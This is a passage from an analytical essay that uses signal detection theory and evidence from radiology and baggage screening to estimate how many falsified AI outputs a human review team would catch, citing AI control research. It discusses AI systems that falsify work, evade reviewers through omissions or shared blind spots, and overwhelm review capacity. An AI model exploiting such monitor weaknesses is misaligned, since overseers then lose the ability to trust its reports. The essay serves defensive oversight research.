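| Mammogram readers, half of cases with cancer | 1.79 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Needed to catch half | 2.33 | 50% | 5.0 |
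| Needed to catch 90% | 3.61 | 90% | 9.0 |

With the radiologists' d′, the team would miss more than eight of the ten fakes. It would still catch 16 times as many as a team that picked 100 outputs at random.

The choice of inspector makes a large difference. The radiologists in the X-ray test scored between 58% and 92%, according to RSNA. If they had no bias toward either answer, those scores correspond to d′ values of 0.4 and 2.8, and to hit rates of 3% and 69% under the 1% cap. The highest of the 17 scores was probably helped a little by luck. Years of experience did not predict the scores, so an organisation would have to test its inspectors to find the good ones.

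The estimate assumes that investigators recognize every fake they examine. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that research on *AI control*, which designs safeguards that should work even if an AI system tries to subvert them, often makes the same assumption about human audits. If investigators missed 30% of the fakes they examined, the team's hit rate would fall from 16% to 11%.

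### Changing the budget and the base rate

A team that can investigate more outputs can use a lower threshold. The next table keeps the 10,000 outputs and 10 fakes and changes only the number of investigations.

| Investigations per week | Hit rate, d′ of 0.28 | Hit rate, d′ of 1.35 | Hit rate, d′ of 1.79 | d′ needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 6% | 14% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2% | 16% | 30% | 3.6 |
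| 500 | 9% | 38% | 56% | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 53% | 69% | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 29% | 69% | 83% | 2.1 |

Investigations bring diminishing returns. At a d′ of 1.35, reviewers find one fake per 61 investigations in the first 100, but only about one per 180 in the next 400. At half an hour per investigation, each fake found in those 400 takes about 90 hours of work.

A rise in volume has the opposite effect. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the review team's queue grew that much but its budget stayed the same, it could tolerate false alarms on only 0.37% of sound outputs. The hit rate would drop from 16% to 9%, and about 25 fakes would get through each week instead of 8.

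The next table changes the base rate, with 100 investigations and a d′ of 1.35.

| Fakes among 10,000 outputs | Hit rate | Caught | Missed | Investigations that find a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 8.4 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 76 | 924 | 76% |

The hit rate falls when fakes are very common because correct flags use up the investigation budget. This case is the least worrying because three in four investigations would find a fake, and the organisation would presumably stop using the system. With one fake a week, the team would find one about every six weeks, after about 600 investigations, and a manager might well conclude that the work was pointless.

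The team could also have an AI system screen the outputs first. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers detected planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. Such a reviewer would flag between 1,700 and 5,000 outputs a week, far too many to investigate. But if people reviewed only those outputs, they could accept a false-alarm rate of 2% to 6% and still stay within 100 investigations, which would raise their hit rate from 16% to between 24% and 42%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the AI catches all ten fakes and that the sound outputs it flags look no more suspicious to people than the rest.

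Settings that suit a test with many errors can work very badly in a queue with few. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving AI overseers a detailed record of how the work was done lowered their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the record is worth providing if a miss does more harm than about 15 false alarms. With 10 fakes among 10,000 items a week, it would prevent 0.14 misses and add about 2,100 false alarms each week, so a miss would have to do more harm than about 15,000 false alarms.

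### Ten attempts by one system

The case for inspection is stronger if the same AI system produced all ten fakes. Suppose that each has an independent 16% chance of being caught. The chance that the team catches at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 83%

The same calculation gives 19% for a d′ of 0.28 and 97% for a d′ of 1.79. Inspectors can therefore miss most individual fakes and still be likely to discover that a system falsifies its work.

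The value of that discovery depends on what the organisation does next. If it only corrects the fakes it catches, it removes 1.6 of the ten on average. If it responds to one confirmed fake by checking everything the system produced that week, and those checks miss nothing, it removes 8.3 on average. For a system that produced 200 of the 10,000 outputs, the wider check would take 100 hours. If one system produced all 10,000, checking everything would take 5,000 hours, and it would make more sense to withdraw the system and study how it came to falsify its work. For either response, the organisation needs to record which system produced each output and recognise that a false output may not be an ordinary mistake.

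Catching one fake does little good if missing another can cause irreversible damage. At a 16% hit rate, an average of about five fakes would get through before the team caught one. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, the team would need a 99% chance of catching each one, which requires a d′ of about 4.6. Gan and Gan note that any attack that gets through counts in tests of AI control, so the detection target applies to each attempt.

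The 83% also depends on the ten chances being independent, and they probably aren't. One system is likely to falsify in similar ways each time, because the same training shaped all its outputs. Reviewers who miss one fake will therefore tend to miss similar ones. The average hit rate is about 16% in every row of the table.

| How the fakes differ | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|
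| Every fake has the same independent 16% chance | 83% |
| Half of systems make fakes that reviewers catch 33% of the time, and half make fakes they never catch | 49% |
| One system in six makes fakes that reviewers always catch, and the others make fakes they never catch | about 16% |

Blind spots of this kind occur. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39% of the silent defects on average. At that rate, ten independent attempts would almost certainly catch at least one defect. But only one person in 12 fixed the timetable error. If ten different programmers each checked one error like that, there would be a 42% chance that they missed all ten.

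AI reviewers also miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An AI system that misled its reviewers only by leaving things out might get past this panel every time. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined result is weak evidence of how the panel would perform with limited resources to investigate.

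Discovering a shared blind spot can also help the team find other fakes it missed, because those fakes are similar. If an investigation shows that a system invents experiments, reviewers know to look for invented experiments in its other outputs.

### Do figures from medical images apply to AI oversight?

The d′ values in this estimate come from people who looked at faces, X-rays and mammograms. The true d′ could be much lower for falsified AI work.

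One reason is that a falsification may change only a small part of an otherwise genuine output. Radiologists had a d′ of 0.6 for artificial tumours in real CT scans, which gives a hit rate of 4% under the 1% cap. The peer reviewers who judged altered research images had a d′ of zero, so a similar team would do no better than investigating at random. The forgers in that experiment had also discarded their failed attempts, and training on human approval can unintentionally have a similar effect.

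The reviewer may also know less than the AI system. A radiologist who misses a tumour can usually see it once someone points it out, but a reviewer may be unable to follow the system's argument even with the error marked. Gan and Gan's model excludes errors that people can't evaluate, and d′ measured on easier material doesn't show how well reviewers would detect them.

People may also take less care in everyday work than in an experiment. Before their programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake and when the system had done well before. Some did so deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards.

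The main reason to expect better results is that a reviewer of text or code can do more than look at it, such as run a program, look up a citation or ask the system to explain a step. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which an AI auditor found far more of the flaws in AI-run research projects when it had the logs and code than when it had only the finished paper. The logs and code would probably help human reviewers too. Organisations can also warn and train their reviewers, although the d′ of 1.35 already comes from radiologists who had been warned.

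These advantages take time to use, and nobody can test a program in a 36-second look. In a queue of 10,000 outputs, the first look mostly decides which ones get a proper check, so a fake that looks sound at first glance never reaches the stage where running the code or looking up the source would expose it. If software can run such a check on every output, as it can for whether a citation exists, the 1% cap no longer matters for that kind of fake.

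The experiments closest to real oversight had people review AI agents' work. Reviewers who judged a web-browsing agent's answers could search the web and inspect the agent's record, and had a d′ of about 1.5. With the 1% cap on false alarms, that would give a hit rate of 20%, close to the figure for radiologists, but the reviewers had about five minutes per answer and half of the answers were wrong. The programmers' 39% can't be converted without a false-alarm rate. Neither experiment had rare errors, a large queue or a system trained to get past its reviewers, and no published experiment seems to combine all three.

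Academic publishing provides some evidence from a real review queue. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The reviewers were specialists and could have exposed these references by looking them up. The estimate doesn't give a hit rate, because we don't know how many other such papers the reviewers stopped, but it shows that invented references can get past specialists who don't check them.

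### Published estimates and doubts about the comparison

Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the calculation closest to this one. They use the same equal-width model to calculate how much skill reviewers need if the software that normally helps them fails. For example, catching 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 2.9, which matches the 500-investigation row above. They use assumed values rather than measurements from a real team.

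Gan and Gan point out that reviewers' skill can change, which the weekly estimate leaves out. Better checking software makes human skill less valuable while the software works, so an organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their illustration, the organisation with the best software catches 99.3% of errors while the software works and only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with weaker software, which has kept its reviewers in practice, catches 86.8% and 75.0% respectively. They also cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A loss of skill could explain this, but so could a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort.

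No one seems to have published a critique specifically of using radiology to predict how well people will oversee AI, but both of these papers give reasons for caution. Gan and Gan write that the clinical and aviation evidence they cite concerns ordinary automation and does not establish how well people would review AI research. Their model also assumes that errors don't adapt to the reviewers, but an attacker could choose untested kinds of error, make many attempts or produce more outputs than people can inspect.

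Naito notes that someone reading a thermometer knows what kind of statement the reading is, while a reader of AI-written text must first work out whether a passage is a factual report, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different check. A radiologist reading a mammogram is closer to the thermometer reader. Naito also excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from his argument about overload, because a hospital can control its caseload in a way that a patent office or journal can't.

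These differences make radiology a poor source for the exact d′ of an AI review team, but a better one for how a limited number of flags affects experts, since that effect depends less on the material they inspect.

### What happens when experts may flag only a few cases

*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) directly tested a cap on flags. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists could flag as many as they liked the first time, 30 the second and 20 the third.

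| Limit on flags | Median hit rate | Median false-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 1.7 |
| 30 of 200 | 65% | 8% | 1.8 |
| 20 of 200 | 55% | 5% | 1.8 |

The readers missed many more cancers under the cap, about as many more as the equal-width model predicts, since d′ hardly changed. Extending the model to a 1% false-alarm rate would give a hit rate of about 29%. But the experiment had only five readers and tested no false-alarm rate below 5%, so we can't tell from it whether the model still holds at 1%.

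These radiologists could change their earlier answers, and the software showed how many flags they had used. A review team needs something similar. Its members may become reluctant to call anything false because fakes are rare. That won't matter if they give each output a suspicion score and the team investigates the 100 highest. If they only answer yes or no, the team may leave many of its 100 flags unused. A team that flagged 20 outputs instead of 100 would catch 6% of the fakes instead of 16%.

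### Why the estimate could be too low

Dutch breast screening operates close to the 1% cap and catches far more cancers than the equal-width model predicts. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues had 21 radiologists score their suspicion on a tablet during normal work. In 40,829 readings, the radiologists flagged 921 women and caught 236 of 315 cancers, a hit rate of 75% at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. At that false-alarm rate, the equal-width model predicts a hit rate of only 41% from their AUC of 0.91.

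The national programme as a whole has had similar results. Sankatsing, Fracheboud and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital*, analysed 7.3 million screening examinations and found a hit rate of 71.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Both studies count cancers diagnosed within two years as misses, including some that were not yet visible, so the readers' hit rate for visible cancers may be higher.

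The likely explanation is that the curve for cancers is much wider than the curve for healthy tissue, because some cancers are obvious and others nearly invisible. Radiologists using a strict threshold still catch the obvious ones, and lowering it adds few of the others. Van der Waal and colleagues estimate that flagging one percentage point fewer women would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, while flagging one point more would find only 0.29 more. Even after the reduction, the radiologists would catch about two thirds of the cancers with false alarms below 1%.

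Airport screeners show the same pattern. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to search X-rays of bags, at first normally and then with a greater readiness to raise the alarm. The screeners' d′ fell when they became readier to flag, although their ability presumably had not changed. A model with unequal curves removed this apparent decline. It adds a slope, s, which is the width of the curve for harmless items divided by the width of the curve for targets:

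z(hit rate) = a + s × z(false-alarm rate)

Setting s to 1 gives the equal-width model, in which a equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues found that an s of 0.6 fitted this experiment. In another experiment, they estimated an s of 0.5 from the confidence ratings of 124 screeners.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope, s. If inspectors score 75% with no bias when half the items are fake, an s of 0.6 gives an a of 1.08 and a hit rate of 38% at 1% false alarms, compared with 16% when s is 1. The extra catches would mostly be crude fakes. If a system's ten fakes were all good, the team's chance of catching any of them would be much lower than a 38% hit rate suggests.

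The slope could also be above 1. If a forger polishes every fake while honest work varies from tidy to very odd, the curve for sound outputs will be wider than the curve for fakes. With an s of 1.5, the same inspectors would catch only 4% of the fakes. Nobody seems to have measured the slope for falsified AI reports, so a score of 75% in a balanced test is compatible with a wide range of hit rates in the queue.

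### Errors in the measured d′

Sensitivity may also differ between the test and the job. In the study by Evans and colleagues, mammogram readers' d′ was 1.79 in the laboratory and about 1.37 in the clinic, where cancers were rare. Using the clinic's figure would lower the hit rate under the 1% cap from 30% to 17%. Unequal curves like those of the airport screeners don't explain the drop in d′, because they would make it rise as readers became more reluctant to flag.

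The clinic's d′ was uncertain, and most other research suggests that rarity affects the threshold far more than sensitivity. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this as a consistent finding. Their own meta-analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications, but it includes only studies in which at least 1% of items were targets. The review team's base rate is a tenth of that minimum.

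A false-alarm rate of 1% is also hard to measure. In a test with 100 sound outputs, one accidental false alarm would produce that rate. Even an inspector who raised no false alarms would have to judge about 300 sound outputs before a tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Most experiments on AI oversight have used far fewer, so their hit rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are extrapolations.

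An organisation can replace the borrowed figures by testing its own reviewers. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test, in verified analyses and scoring both misses and false alarms. With 100 flawed and 100 clean cases, they put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25. If the measured d′ is 1.35, the true value could easily be as low as 0.85 or as high as 1.85, giving a hit rate from 7% to 32% under the 1% cap. They also recommend checking the slope before relying on d′.
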